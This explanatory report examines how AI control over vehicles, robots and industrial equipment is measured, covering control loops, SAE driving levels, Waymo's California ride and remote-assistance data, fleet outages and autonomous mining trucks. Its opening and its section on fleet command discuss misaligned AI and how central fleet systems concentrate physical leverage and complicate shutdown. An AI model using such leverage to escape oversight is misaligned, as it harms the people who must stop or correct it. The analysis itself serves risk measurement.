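# Counting AI control over vehicles, robots and industrial equipment

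## What counts as AI control of a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now steers taxis, assigns tasks to warehouse robots, and adjusts cooling plants and batteries. Companies, regulators and trade bodies publish counts of such machines, but they do not all count the same thing. A figure may cover every car with a driving feature installed, or only the trips that cars completed with nobody at the wheel. A plant may be called "AI-controlled" whether the software moves the valves itself or only makes suggestions to an operator, who decides how to respond. Comparing such figures requires some terms from control engineering and from the standards that engineers and regulators have written for automation.

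People count these machines for commercial reasons and because of concerns about AI safety. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some people expect that such a system could do only limited damage because it has so few machines to act with. Others dispute this, but if access to machines does limit the damage, someone should measure that access and keep measuring it as it grows. RAND, the US policy research organisation, has warned that the convergence of robotics and frontier AI threatens to worsen national security risks. Without figures, it is hard to judge how far that convergence has gone.

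### One control loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and acting that keeps a machine or process operating as intended. The US standards institute NIST describes this loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual on protecting industrial equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, a part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a valve, switch or motor. The actuator changes the process, and the sensor measures the result to begin the next cycle.

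A room thermostat with its furnace has all of these parts. In the worked example in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is holding a house at 55°F. At six in the morning the set point rises to 65°F, so the thermostat opens the gas valve and lights the furnace. When the temperature climbs slightly above 65°F, the thermostat shuts the furnace off. The house then cools to slightly below 65°F, and the furnace comes on again. The thermostat measures the temperature in only one room, so heat near it can leave other rooms cold. One of the textbook's writers put new ovens against the wall behind his thermostat, and now his study gets too cold when the ovens are on in cold weather.

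Cruise control in a car works on the same principle, with the speedometer as the sensor and the throttle as the actuator. The chapter puts numbers on what the feedback is worth. Suppose that near 65 mph each extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. A controller without feedback just sets the throttle angle to the desired speed divided by ten. On the flat that gives exactly 65 mph; on a 1% hill the car drops to 60. A controller with feedback instead takes the gap between desired and measured speed, multiplies it by ten, and uses the result as the throttle angle. If r is the desired speed, y the actual speed and w the grade in percent, then

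y = 10 × 10(r − y) − 5w, which gives y = (100r − 5w) / 101.

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. On the flat, the car settles at about 64.4 mph, because a controller that reacts only to error needs some error to keep the throttle open. The PID controller, a very common design, is still a few lines of arithmetic written by an engineer, but it adds two terms. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online textbook summary, an integral term drives the steady error to zero, and a derivative term anticipates where the error is heading.

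### The layers above the loop

In a large plant, one control loop often provides the set point for another. NIST describes nested loops with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. In one of its example layouts, a control centre collects data from remote sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send new set points to the equipment there. Local controllers run each site between these updates, and a regional centre sits above the control centre. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), a professional body for control engineers, found that PID loops were still dominant in the process industries, but reported that a significant economic gain usually requires another layer of software to optimise the loops' set points.

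AI can work at an upper layer of a machine's control system while a fixed rule still runs the loop below it. Some home thermostats use a motion detector and past patterns to learn what temperature the household wants and when. The Pearson chapter classes that learning as AI, yet the furnace can still switch on and off by the old rule. Van Niekerk, Le Roux and Craig (2026), in *Artificial intelligence based learning methods for the automatic tuning*, compared ways of using AI to tune industrial PID controllers, with grinding mills among the applications. There the AI picks the controller's settings, and a fixed rule then runs the machine. Whether such a mill counts as AI-controlled depends on which layer one means.

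Driving also involves layers of control. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's vocabulary for automated cars, distinguishes three: split-second corrections to steering and braking; the choice of manoeuvres, such as when to overtake; and strategic choices of where to go, when and by what route. In a private car, the owner still makes the strategic choices. In a driverless taxi service, fleet software (the central system that assigns tasks or routes to many machines and can update or stop them) may also choose timing, routes and even destinations, within purposes the operator sets.

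A human usually supervises the software, but may do little. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere helps a driverless vehicle or robot when it cannot determine how to proceed. SAE gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to continue. The car still does all the driving. If the remote worker steers and brakes in real time, SAE classifies that as remote driving, which is not automation.

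### Advice or action, rules or learning

In advisory use, software recommends an action and a person carries it out or approves it. In closed-loop control, as the term applies to AI, software acts on the equipment directly, with no person approving each action. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any controller that takes account of its own measured results, as the better of the two cruise controls does.)

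It is a separate matter where the controller's behaviour came from. Programmed control follows rules or paths that engineers wrote in advance. Learned control follows a model trained on data or by trial and error. All four combinations are possible:

| | Advisory use | Closed-loop control |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmed** | A sensor in a server room raises a heat alarm, and staff switch on a spare air-conditioning unit | A rail control system stops a train before it enters a flooded section |
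| **Learned** | A trained model runs beside a factory controller, and engineers study what it would have done | A robot arm grasps objects in a way it acquired by trial and error |

The programmed examples come from NIST. The trained model beside the factory controller fits least well of the four. Control Design, a trade magazine, describes testing software in such a "shadow loop" and warns that automatic changes could damage equipment. But this setup is fully advisory only once someone acts on the output.

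Learned control also changes the safety problem. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, the researcher Robey points out that older robots could often just shut down at predefined limits because engineers could foresee most of the risks. AI-enabled robots respond to many more kinds of input, so a complete list of limits is much harder to write.

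### Why most automation is not AI

Some automated systems, such as cruise control, contain no AI. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require this capacity to infer and exclude systems that run only on rules people wrote. The Commission's examples of AI include a robot arm that learned to grasp through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. An ordinary thermostat and a plain PID loop do not qualify, so a factory can be almost wholly automated and add nothing to a count of AI. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence System Definition* (2025) lists more exclusions from the guidelines, including spreadsheets,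 forecasts based on simple averages, and chess programs that only search through possible moves by a fixed procedure.

The boundary of the definition is unclear, though. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic behind which examples are included and which are excluded. For instance, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques but excludes systems that speed up or approximate traditional optimisation. Model predictive control, which forecasts a plant's behaviour from a mathematical model and picks the best next move, has been standard in various industries since the 1980s and could arguably be included or excluded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning. A plant's owner therefore has some freedom over whether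 to call an optimiser AI, and that choice affects the count.

### The SAE driving levels

For cars, the usual yardstick is SAE's set of six levels, which sort driving features by how person and system divide the work.

- Level 0: the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
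- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system also copes with its own failures, by bringing the car to a safe stop if need be. The set conditions still apply.
- Level 5: as Level 4, but anywhere a typical driver could reasonably drive.

A vehicle can have a high level of driving automation without using AI. SAE notes that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles on enclosed courses, where barriers keep out most of what makes driving hard. Conventional cruise control is Level 0 because it does not respond to traffic.

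Manufacturers assign SAE levels based on what they designed a feature to do, and SAE holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. A prototype with a Level 4 system is still Level 4 when a test driver sits ready to take over, so a count of "Level 4 vehicles" can include cars that a person supervises for every mile.

### Physical AI

"Physical AI" is a broader label that covers cars, robots and factory equipment. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab on the subject, define it in a 2026 essay as AI that acts directly in the physical world. A device qualifies if it is intelligent, has at least one actuator and acts with a degree of autonomy. The definition includes robots, drones, autonomous vehicles and autonomous production systems, but excludes AI that acts through human intermediaries.

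Requiring an actuator is practical because devices are far easier to count than influence. But it excludes advisory use, even in a control room where the operator approves every recommendation as a formality. (The EU definition, by contrast, includes recommendations.) The requirement also excludes AI that hires or persuades people to do physical work.

Software with no body of its own is harder to classify. A program that dispatches a fleet, or a language model with a login to a plant's controls, has no motor but may control many machines that do. Whether it counts depends on whether one looks at the software alone or together with the equipment it commands. The definition also depends heavily on the word "intelligent". Without that word, a thermostat wired to a furnace would count, because it has an actuator and some autonomy.

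### Stock and flow

A stock is the number of machines that exist on a given date. A flow is the activity over a period, such as rides, miles or units sold. If a firm sells 1,000 robots a year for five years, and its customers scrap 200 a year from the third year on, then sales in the fifth year are 1,000, total sales are 5,000, and the stock at the end is 4,400. Any of the three could appear in a headline as the number of robots. A flow can also change while the stock stays the same, as when 100 taxis go from 10 rides a day each to 20.

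A machine can carry AI software without using it. SAE asks writers to distinguish a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system from one that the system is operating. An equipped car whose owner always drives by hand counts toward the number of equipped vehicles but adds no automated miles.

### Four questions for every count

SAE strongly discourages using the word "control" without qualification, because its legal, technical and everyday meanings differ. It advises anyone who does use the word to specify what a human designer has fixed and what authority a person or computer has over the rest. For a count of machines, this means answering four questions.

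1. What does the software decide? A useful answer names the layer. A model that picks a room's target temperature has a different job from one that fires the furnace, and a system that assigns tasks to robots may leave every motor to programmed control.

2. Who can override it, and how fast? Driving systems at Levels 1 to 3 must disengage at once when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the system may delay, for instance until it has steered the car out of a convoy too tight for a human driver, and in a vehicle with no controls for a driver the passenger may be able to demand only a stop. In industry, NIST notes that people may be unable to keep up with some processes, so a supervisor there has to work through set points or shutdowns. Alt and colleagues worry about robots spread across warehouses, hospitals and homes, where shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require physical intervention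 at each site. A permanent network connection would be quicker, but it brings security risks of its own.

3. How many machines does one command reach? A thermostat commands one furnace. A large industrial control centre may supervise hundreds of remote units. Ten thousand robots on separate local programs give nobody much power, whereas the same robots under one fleet system give a good deal to whoever, or whatever, runs it. Machines can also act in step without any common command. *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that robots sharing the same model weights, the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour, fail the same way at the same moment.

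4. What is each machine able to do? This is the question of physical leverage, meaning how much change in the physical world a controller can cause or prevent. Alt and colleagues tie the risk to the sophistication of the AI, its capacity to act as an agent, and the machine's degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways it can move. The actuator's power and range matter as well. A furnace can heat a house or let it go cold, and better software will not get anything else out of it. An airport shuttle on an enclosed course and a taxi on an open road each add one to a count of Level 4 vehicles, but only the taxi can turn down a different street.

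## Driverless cars: rides, miles and remote help

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller ones, and the main Chinese operators are Baidu (under the name Apollo Go), Pony.ai and WeRide. Robotaxis are unusually well documented for machines under AI control, mostly because California makes operators file figures on rides, miles and collisions every quarter. Elsewhere, the public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to announce.

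### How a robotaxi divides the work

Onboard software drives a robotaxi, fleet software matches cars to riders and tells idle cars where to go, and remote assistance staff help in doubtful cases.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, divides a robotaxi's working day into three periods in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A car is in Period 1 while it waits to be matched with a passenger, Period 2 while it drives to the pick-up, and Period 3 while the passenger is aboard. The customer's request determines where the car goes in Periods 2 and 3, but the operator's fleet software decides where it drives in Period 1, when no customer has requested it.

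The car usually initiates remote help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its staff do not watch over particular vehicles. The onboard software sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, an agent replies with advice, and the software uses or rejects it. In a letter to the US Senate, Waymo added that the exchange takes seconds, that the car keeps driving itself meanwhile, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. In Waymo's example, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes merging back into the road, and the car does so.

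### What remote staff can do to the car

Waymo wrote that letter in reply to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote workers. The replies, which his office published, are the most detailed public account of what these workers can do, but they come from the companies themselves.

At Waymo, ordinary remote agents check whether a car is occupied or dirty and suggest paths around obstacles, but they cannot steer. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a senior team in the United States can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it reaches the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this option outside training.

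Tesla gives its staff more power. They can change a car's path or destination, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it directly, which SAE would class as remote driving. Tesla says they can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving and its driving software grants access, and that the car then goes no faster than 10 mph. However, internal software assigns operators to cars that have sent a request for help, and operators cannot pick a car and connect to it themselves.

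Zoox says its staff can assess a scene or suggest a path but cannot drive. Waymo told Markey that, unlike "other U.S. and Chinese companies", it has never used remote driving. That is a competitor's description, but it is consistent with a service Baidu presented in 2020, in which a person at a remote console takes control of the car over a 5G link in an emergency. Chinese operators therefore probably shouldn't be assumed to use Waymo's advice-only model.

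Communication delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Waymo argues that late advice does no harm because the car checks any advice against what it sees at that moment.

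The check has failed at least once. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but an agent's "advice" can move a car somewhere it should not go. An agent's influence is still narrow because it reaches one car at a time, usually at the car's request.

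### How California collects its figures

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether those cars may carry passengers. People have often used the DMV's "disengagement" reports, which record when a test car's automation is switched off, to judge how much the cars depend on humans. But the DMV does not require these reports for driving under a deployment permit, the kind that covers Waymo's commercial service. The best-known measure of human intervention therefore leaves out almost all of the driving relevant to this section.

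The CPUC's quarterly filings do cover that service. Operators file them a month after each calendar quarter ends, with a row for each trip and a record for each incident. Since the 2024 decision they also have to report "stoppage events", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. This excludes waiting at a red light. The minimum duration is 30 seconds for fleet-wide statistics and two minutes for a detailed report, which says, for instance, whether the car was blocking a bus lane or a fire station.

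Much of this never reaches the public. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim's 2026 journal article on the filings, describes the published versions as highly redacted at the operators' request. The readable parts are mainly monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles in each period. These give California good public data on what robotaxis do, but there is no reliable count of the cars. Platform Aeronaut's data site, *California CPUC AV Reporting*, found only 134 vehicle identifiers across all operators' filings, when Waymo alone had about 2,000 cars in the state.

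These totals come from regulatory filings. They are more trustworthy than a press release because a company that misreports to its regulator risks its permit, but each operator still compiles its own figures.

### One quarter, several stories

Waymo completed 4.08 million driverless rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter. July and August were weak, but September was Waymo's busiest month in the state to that point, with 1,528,823 rides, or about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported these figures from CPUC filings.

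Over the same three months, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the previous quarter. Whether the service shrank or grew depends on which column one reads:

| Measure | Change, second to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rides | −3% |
| Miles with a passenger aboard | about +4% to +5% |
| All miles | +18% |
| Miles with no ride assigned | +50% |
| Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | no change (4.9) |
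| Remote assistance stops per 100 rides | about +20% |
| Collisions per million miles | about −40% |
| Census tracts in the reported service area | more than tripled since the 2025 filings |

(The entries with "about" are calculated from the other published figures.)

Cars drove most of the extra miles with no rider aboard. The share of all miles driven empty rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, which works out to about 16 million empty miles in the quarter, or 3.9 for every completed ride.

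In August 2023, when Abdelhalim's figures begin, only 36% of Waymo's California miles had a passenger aboard. The share climbed and then levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025, a setback for a taxi company that had been getting more efficient. Empty miles per ride fell from 5.1 to 2.8. From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that human drivers for Uber and Lyft drive more than 40% of their miles without a fare, so a robotaxi fleet that drives nearly half its miles empty is only somewhat worse.

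Hubbard suggests several reasons for the jump in empty miles, but which is right can't be determined from the filings. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers. Some cars may have been driving in new territory that Waymo was preparing to launch. A pause in freeway driving, which ended in late July, may also have left cars badly distributed.

Total miles are probably the best of these measures of how much driving AI does, because the software does the same driving whether or not the car is carrying a passenger. Ride counts leave out empty trips, when nobody is inside to notice a problem or ask the car to stop.

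The service area is the weakest measure in the table. Waymo's filing listed 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. In August, CPUC (2026) had approved Waymo's plans to carry passengers in more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The longer list closely matches that approval. Some of the new tracts may have had no rides, but readers can't check because Waymo redacts the number of trips in each tract.

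Collisions fell from 291 to 201, or 6.0 per million miles, even though the cars drove more. This count also needs care, because the CPUC includes any contact, however minor. On its safety page, Waymo reports that in 41% of its collisions between vehicles or involving a single vehicle, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Over all its driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo chose the method for that comparison, but it uses crash reports that it must file with federal regulators, and it publishes the data so others can check it.

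### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives. California's filings now contain some data on this. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped, about one every 206 miles, or one every 25 rides.

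This figure may understate or overstate how much the cars depend on remote help. It leaves out questions that remote staff answer while a car is moving and, if it follows the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event, very short stops. But some of the stops it counts may not have needed a human. Waymo (2026) pointed out in a filing to the CPUC that nobody can be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop.

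The trend in remote help is easier to interpret than the level. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue. Stops per mile did not change between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter is a short time, and a stop is not the same as a request, so Waymo's claim could still be right. For now, though, more driving means more remote help. The extra help went largely to cars with nobody in them, so stops per ride rose while stops per mile stayed flat.

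Waymo needs few remote agents as long as its cars need help at different times. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars, for a fleet of 3,000 that drove over four million miles a week. California's 161,824 stops average 73 an hour around the clock. If February's staff had handled them all, each agent would have dealt with about one an hour, plus any work from other states and from moving cars.

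### Fleets and rides outside the California filings

Waymo's national figures are available only from the company and the press. Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Phoenix had the most, at 92.1 million, followed by the San Francisco Bay Area with 82.4 million and Los Angeles with 67.1 million. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put the current pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, based on company figures. If that is right, California accounts for 56% to 67% of Waymo's driving, depending on which quarter the figure describes.

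Waymo's latest national ride count in these sources is over 400,000 a week, from February 2026. That figure is clearly out of date, because California alone had reached 357,000 rides a week by September.

Waymo does not regularly publish its fleet size, and estimates vary a little. In September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced a Bloomberg breakdown by city that adds up to at least 3,800 cars, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. In October, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gave 4,000 to 4,500. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gave roughly 4,000, and relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Semafor attributed these targets to people familiar with the plans, so they are not company statements.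 The 2026 target would be very hard to meet, because Waymo would have to double its fleet in the last ten weeks of the year.

Even the number of cities is uncertain. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 in September. Herger's article from the day before gives 13, 14 and 15 in different passages, partly because San José can count as its own city or as part of the Bay Area.

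The other operators publish less. Zoox gives free rides in San Francisco and began charging for rides in Las Vegas in 2026. It also won a federal exemption that lets it deploy up to 2,500 of its purpose-built vehicles a year, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. That figure is a maximum and doesn't show how many vehicles Zoox operates.

Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025. Waymo gave about 2.7 million rides in California that quarter, so the two services were broadly similar in size. Pony.ai reported a fleet of 961 vehicles in November 2025, and WeRide reported nearly 750 robotaxis at around the same time. These three companies' figures are a year older than California's, and all three were expanding, so current numbers are probably higher. The fleet totals may also include cars that still carry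 a safety driver.

| Operator | Figure | Date | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California | 4.08 million rides; 33.3 million miles | Third quarter of 2026 | Regulatory filing |
| Waymo, all cities | About 50 million miles a quarter | October 2026 | Company figures, through the press |
| Waymo, all cities | About 4,000 cars | October 2026 | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Zoox | Up to 2,500 new vehicles a year allowed | July 2026 | Federal exemption (a limit) |
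| Baidu Apollo Go | 3.1 million driverless rides | Third quarter of 2025 | Company statement |
| Pony.ai | 961 vehicles | November 2025 | Company statement |
| WeRide | Nearly 750 robotaxis | Autumn 2025 | Company statement |

The figures in this table can't be meaningfully added together, because they mix rides, miles and cars and come from dates a year apart. They do suggest roughly how small the robotaxi fleet was, with several thousand vehicles across the operators with published fleet figures, compared with more than a billion cars worldwide at the time.

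### Cars that still need a driver

Tesla is missing from the table because its figures are the hardest to classify. Its best-known product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a feature for private cars that can steer, brake and navigate through a whole trip. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver still has to supervise it.

Tesla's driver-supervised feature is used on a much larger scale than robotaxis. Tesla told investors in January 2026 that about 1.1 million customers had it, and by then it had driven more than 7 billion miles in total. Waymo's total six months later was about a twenty-sixth of that. The Tesla cars belong in a count of cars that AI software can physically steer, but not in a count of cars that drive with no person able to grab the wheel. Both counts are useful, but they should not be added together.

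Tesla's taxi services are hard to classify. In its letter to Markey, Tesla described its service in Austin, Texas, as "fully autonomous" since June 2025. But when that service opened, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor it. In California, Tesla carries passengers under the same sort of charter permit as a limousine company. A CPUC official said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there, Road to Autonomy reported. Tesla therefore doesn't have to file the quarterly data that Waymo files with the state, and its cars are left out of the count, though a passenger might find them quite similar to Waymo's.

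Waymo has asked the CPUC to forbid companies that use Level 2 systems from calling their services "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Waymo has a commercial interest in this rule, but the rule would also make the statistics easier to interpret.

### The share of all driving

Waymo's 33.3 million miles in a quarter can be set against everything else on California's roads. In the Federal Highway Administration's annual statistics, vehicles in the state travel roughly 320 billion miles a year, which is about 80 billion a quarter. So:

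33.3 million / 80 billion ≈ 0.04%

About one mile in every 2,400 driven in California, or about 0.042%, was a Waymo mile. I estimated the state's quarterly total by dividing a rounded annual figure from recent years by four, but a 10% error in that total would only put the share between 0.038% and 0.046%. For the country as a whole, the figure is closer to one mile in 16,000, based on 50 million miles a quarter out of about 820 billion.

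The share is growing quickly, though it is still tiny. All the driverless passenger services in California drove a little over two million miles in the three months to May 2024, and the total has grown about sixteenfold in the just over two years since. If Waymo reached 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, California kept its present portion of them and each car drove as far as it does now, the share would rise to about 0.2%. Reaching 1% would take a fleet about 24 times the present size.

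The statewide average also doesn't show how concentrated the cars are. More than 2,000 of them operate in and around San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they are common on some streets. A fault that stopped them all would barely change the state's mileage but could still block a junction for an hour.

### When many cars stop together

In spring 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months, then restored access gradually from the end of July. The cars kept carrying passengers on other roads. Over the same period, Hubbard's figures show California rides falling from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August. They rebounded to 357,000 in September. Other things may have contributed to the dip, but the episode shows that a single company decision can close a whole class of road to thousands of cars.

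The best-documented case of cars stopping without human instruction happened during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which Waymo described in its filing to the CPUC. The outage hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and for the first few hours this worked well enough. But in some cases the car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Around 5 pm these requests rose far above their usual volume. Agents fell behind, and some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was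 still out.

Over those eleven hours, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, nearly two per car. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, fewer than 64 cases, and Waymo knew of two in which first responders moved a car. Waymo stresses that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as traffic jams.

No car had broken down, and each was operating as cautiously as Waymo intended. But hundreds of cars requested the same help at the same time from one small pool of people. A staff large enough to handle unrelated requests can become too small within minutes if many cars run into the same problem at once.

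Waymo now has an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights surge. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there that context and cuts the number of requests. These changes should make a repeat less likely. But they also mean a single entry in a central system can change how every car in a region behaves, so a wrong entry could affect all of them.

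Operators have also withdrawn cars for reasons other than software. Waymo suspended its Los Angeles service during civil unrest in June 2025, and Abdelhalim found a visible drop in statewide trips and miles that month. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, made the most drastic withdrawal. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and then dragged her. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company halted its driverless cars across the country. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Waymo has accounted for all the growth in California's driverless taxi use since then, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

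## Trucks, mining and farm vehicles, and drones

Driverless trucks were working in mines well before robotaxis carried paying passengers. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu (2026) dates its first commercial system to 2008. By July 2026, surface mines worldwide had 5,684 haul trucks that either ran without a driver or were "autonomous-ready", according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). That is somewhat more than the number of taxis Waymo has. Haul trucks carry rock out of open pits, and each can do far more damage than a taxi. A large one weighs over 250 tonnes empty and carries up to 360 tonnes, according to *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining*, a survey of Australian iron-ore mining by Leung, Hill and Melkumyan (2023).

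Figures for highway trucks, farm machines and delivery drones are patchier. For military drones, the most important number isn't public at all.

### Why mines automated early

A mining company controls the roads its trucks use and can keep people off them. The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) recommends separating driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible and controlling access to the area where those trucks operate. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles.

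The driving is also simple, because trucks shuttle between a few shovels and a few dumps on roads that the mine has already mapped. *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (Meng, Tian and Zhang, 2025) describes haul roads with speed limits such as 25 km/h, a ban on overtaking and signals at key junctions. Large mines also had central dispatch systems for their crewed trucks, so a driverless truck could get its instructions from much the same system.

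Labour costs gave companies a reason to use these advantages. A truck that works around the clock typically needs five drivers to cover shifts and leave, according to Komatsu's product page *Autonomous haulage system*, whereas one controller per shift can supervise a whole driverless fleet, even from thousands of kilometres away. In the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia where summer temperatures regularly pass 40°C, companies fly workers in and out, so removing a driver saves travel costs as well as wages.

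Mines were slow to adopt autonomous equipment for more than a decade. In *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, Robarts (2025) blames high capital costs, poor connectivity, the difficulty of integrating older systems, and doubts about the return, particularly at small mines. In 2020, less than 1% of key mining equipment was autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely operated. By November 2025 the share was 4.2%, counting drills and underground machines as well as trucks. Automation is still harder to justify at small sites. At its first quarry project, in Virginia, the American manufacturer Caterpillar set out to automate four trucks that work ten hours a day, whereas its usual customer might have more than 100 running day and night.

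### How a mine assigns a truck

Mining engineers call the choice of where to send each truck the truck dispatching problem. In the flexible version that Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024), in *Digging for Decision Trees*, set out, the system makes a new choice every time a truck finishes loading or unloading. A shift goes roughly like this:

1. The truck leaves its parking area, and the dispatch system sends it to a shovel.
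2. The truck follows a mapped route and joins any queue. In Komatsu's system, a person usually operates the shovel and uses a touch-screen to call the truck into position, then to release it once it is full.
3. The dispatch system picks a destination. Ore goes to a crusher or stockpile, and waste rock goes to a waste dump.
4. The truck dumps its load, and the system picks its next shovel, which may be a different one.

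The system is designed to reduce the time trucks spend waiting. Suppose an empty truck can go to shovel A, five minutes away, where three trucks are ahead of it and each takes four minutes to load. Shovel B is nine minutes away and has no queue. A rule that picks the nearest shovel sends the truck to A, where it waits seven minutes and starts loading after 12, compared with nine at B. A rule that accounts for queues would pick B, unless other trucks were already on their way there.

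None of this requires machine learning, and many mines use less flexible rules. Meng and colleagues report that fixed pairing, in which each truck serves one shovel and one dump, is still the most common method, especially at less automated mines. They trained a dispatcher by reinforcement learning and tested it with 71 trucks in a simulator based on a Chinese coal mine. It moved 11,059 tonnes, compared with 9,018 for a rule based on the shortest processing time and 7,402 for fixed pairing. Sending trucks to random sites moved 8,219 tonnes, more than fixed pairing did, so the simulated fixed plan was probably worse than what a competent mine would use. With small fleets, the learned dispatcher did worse than the traditional rules.

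The largest fleet Robarts reports is 420 autonomous trucks at the Baishihu mine in China. If a single dispatch system runs them all, whoever controls it can idle the entire fleet or redirect it, but only along roads on the system's map.

### What makes a truck stop

A Komatsu truck finds its position with precision GPS and an onboard map. It detects obstacles with radar and laser sensors, and slows or stops when something is in the way. According to Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line*, everyone who enters the autonomous zone at a mine with the company's system carries a device that can immediately stop every autonomous machine in the area. Trucks also stop if they lose the wireless network.

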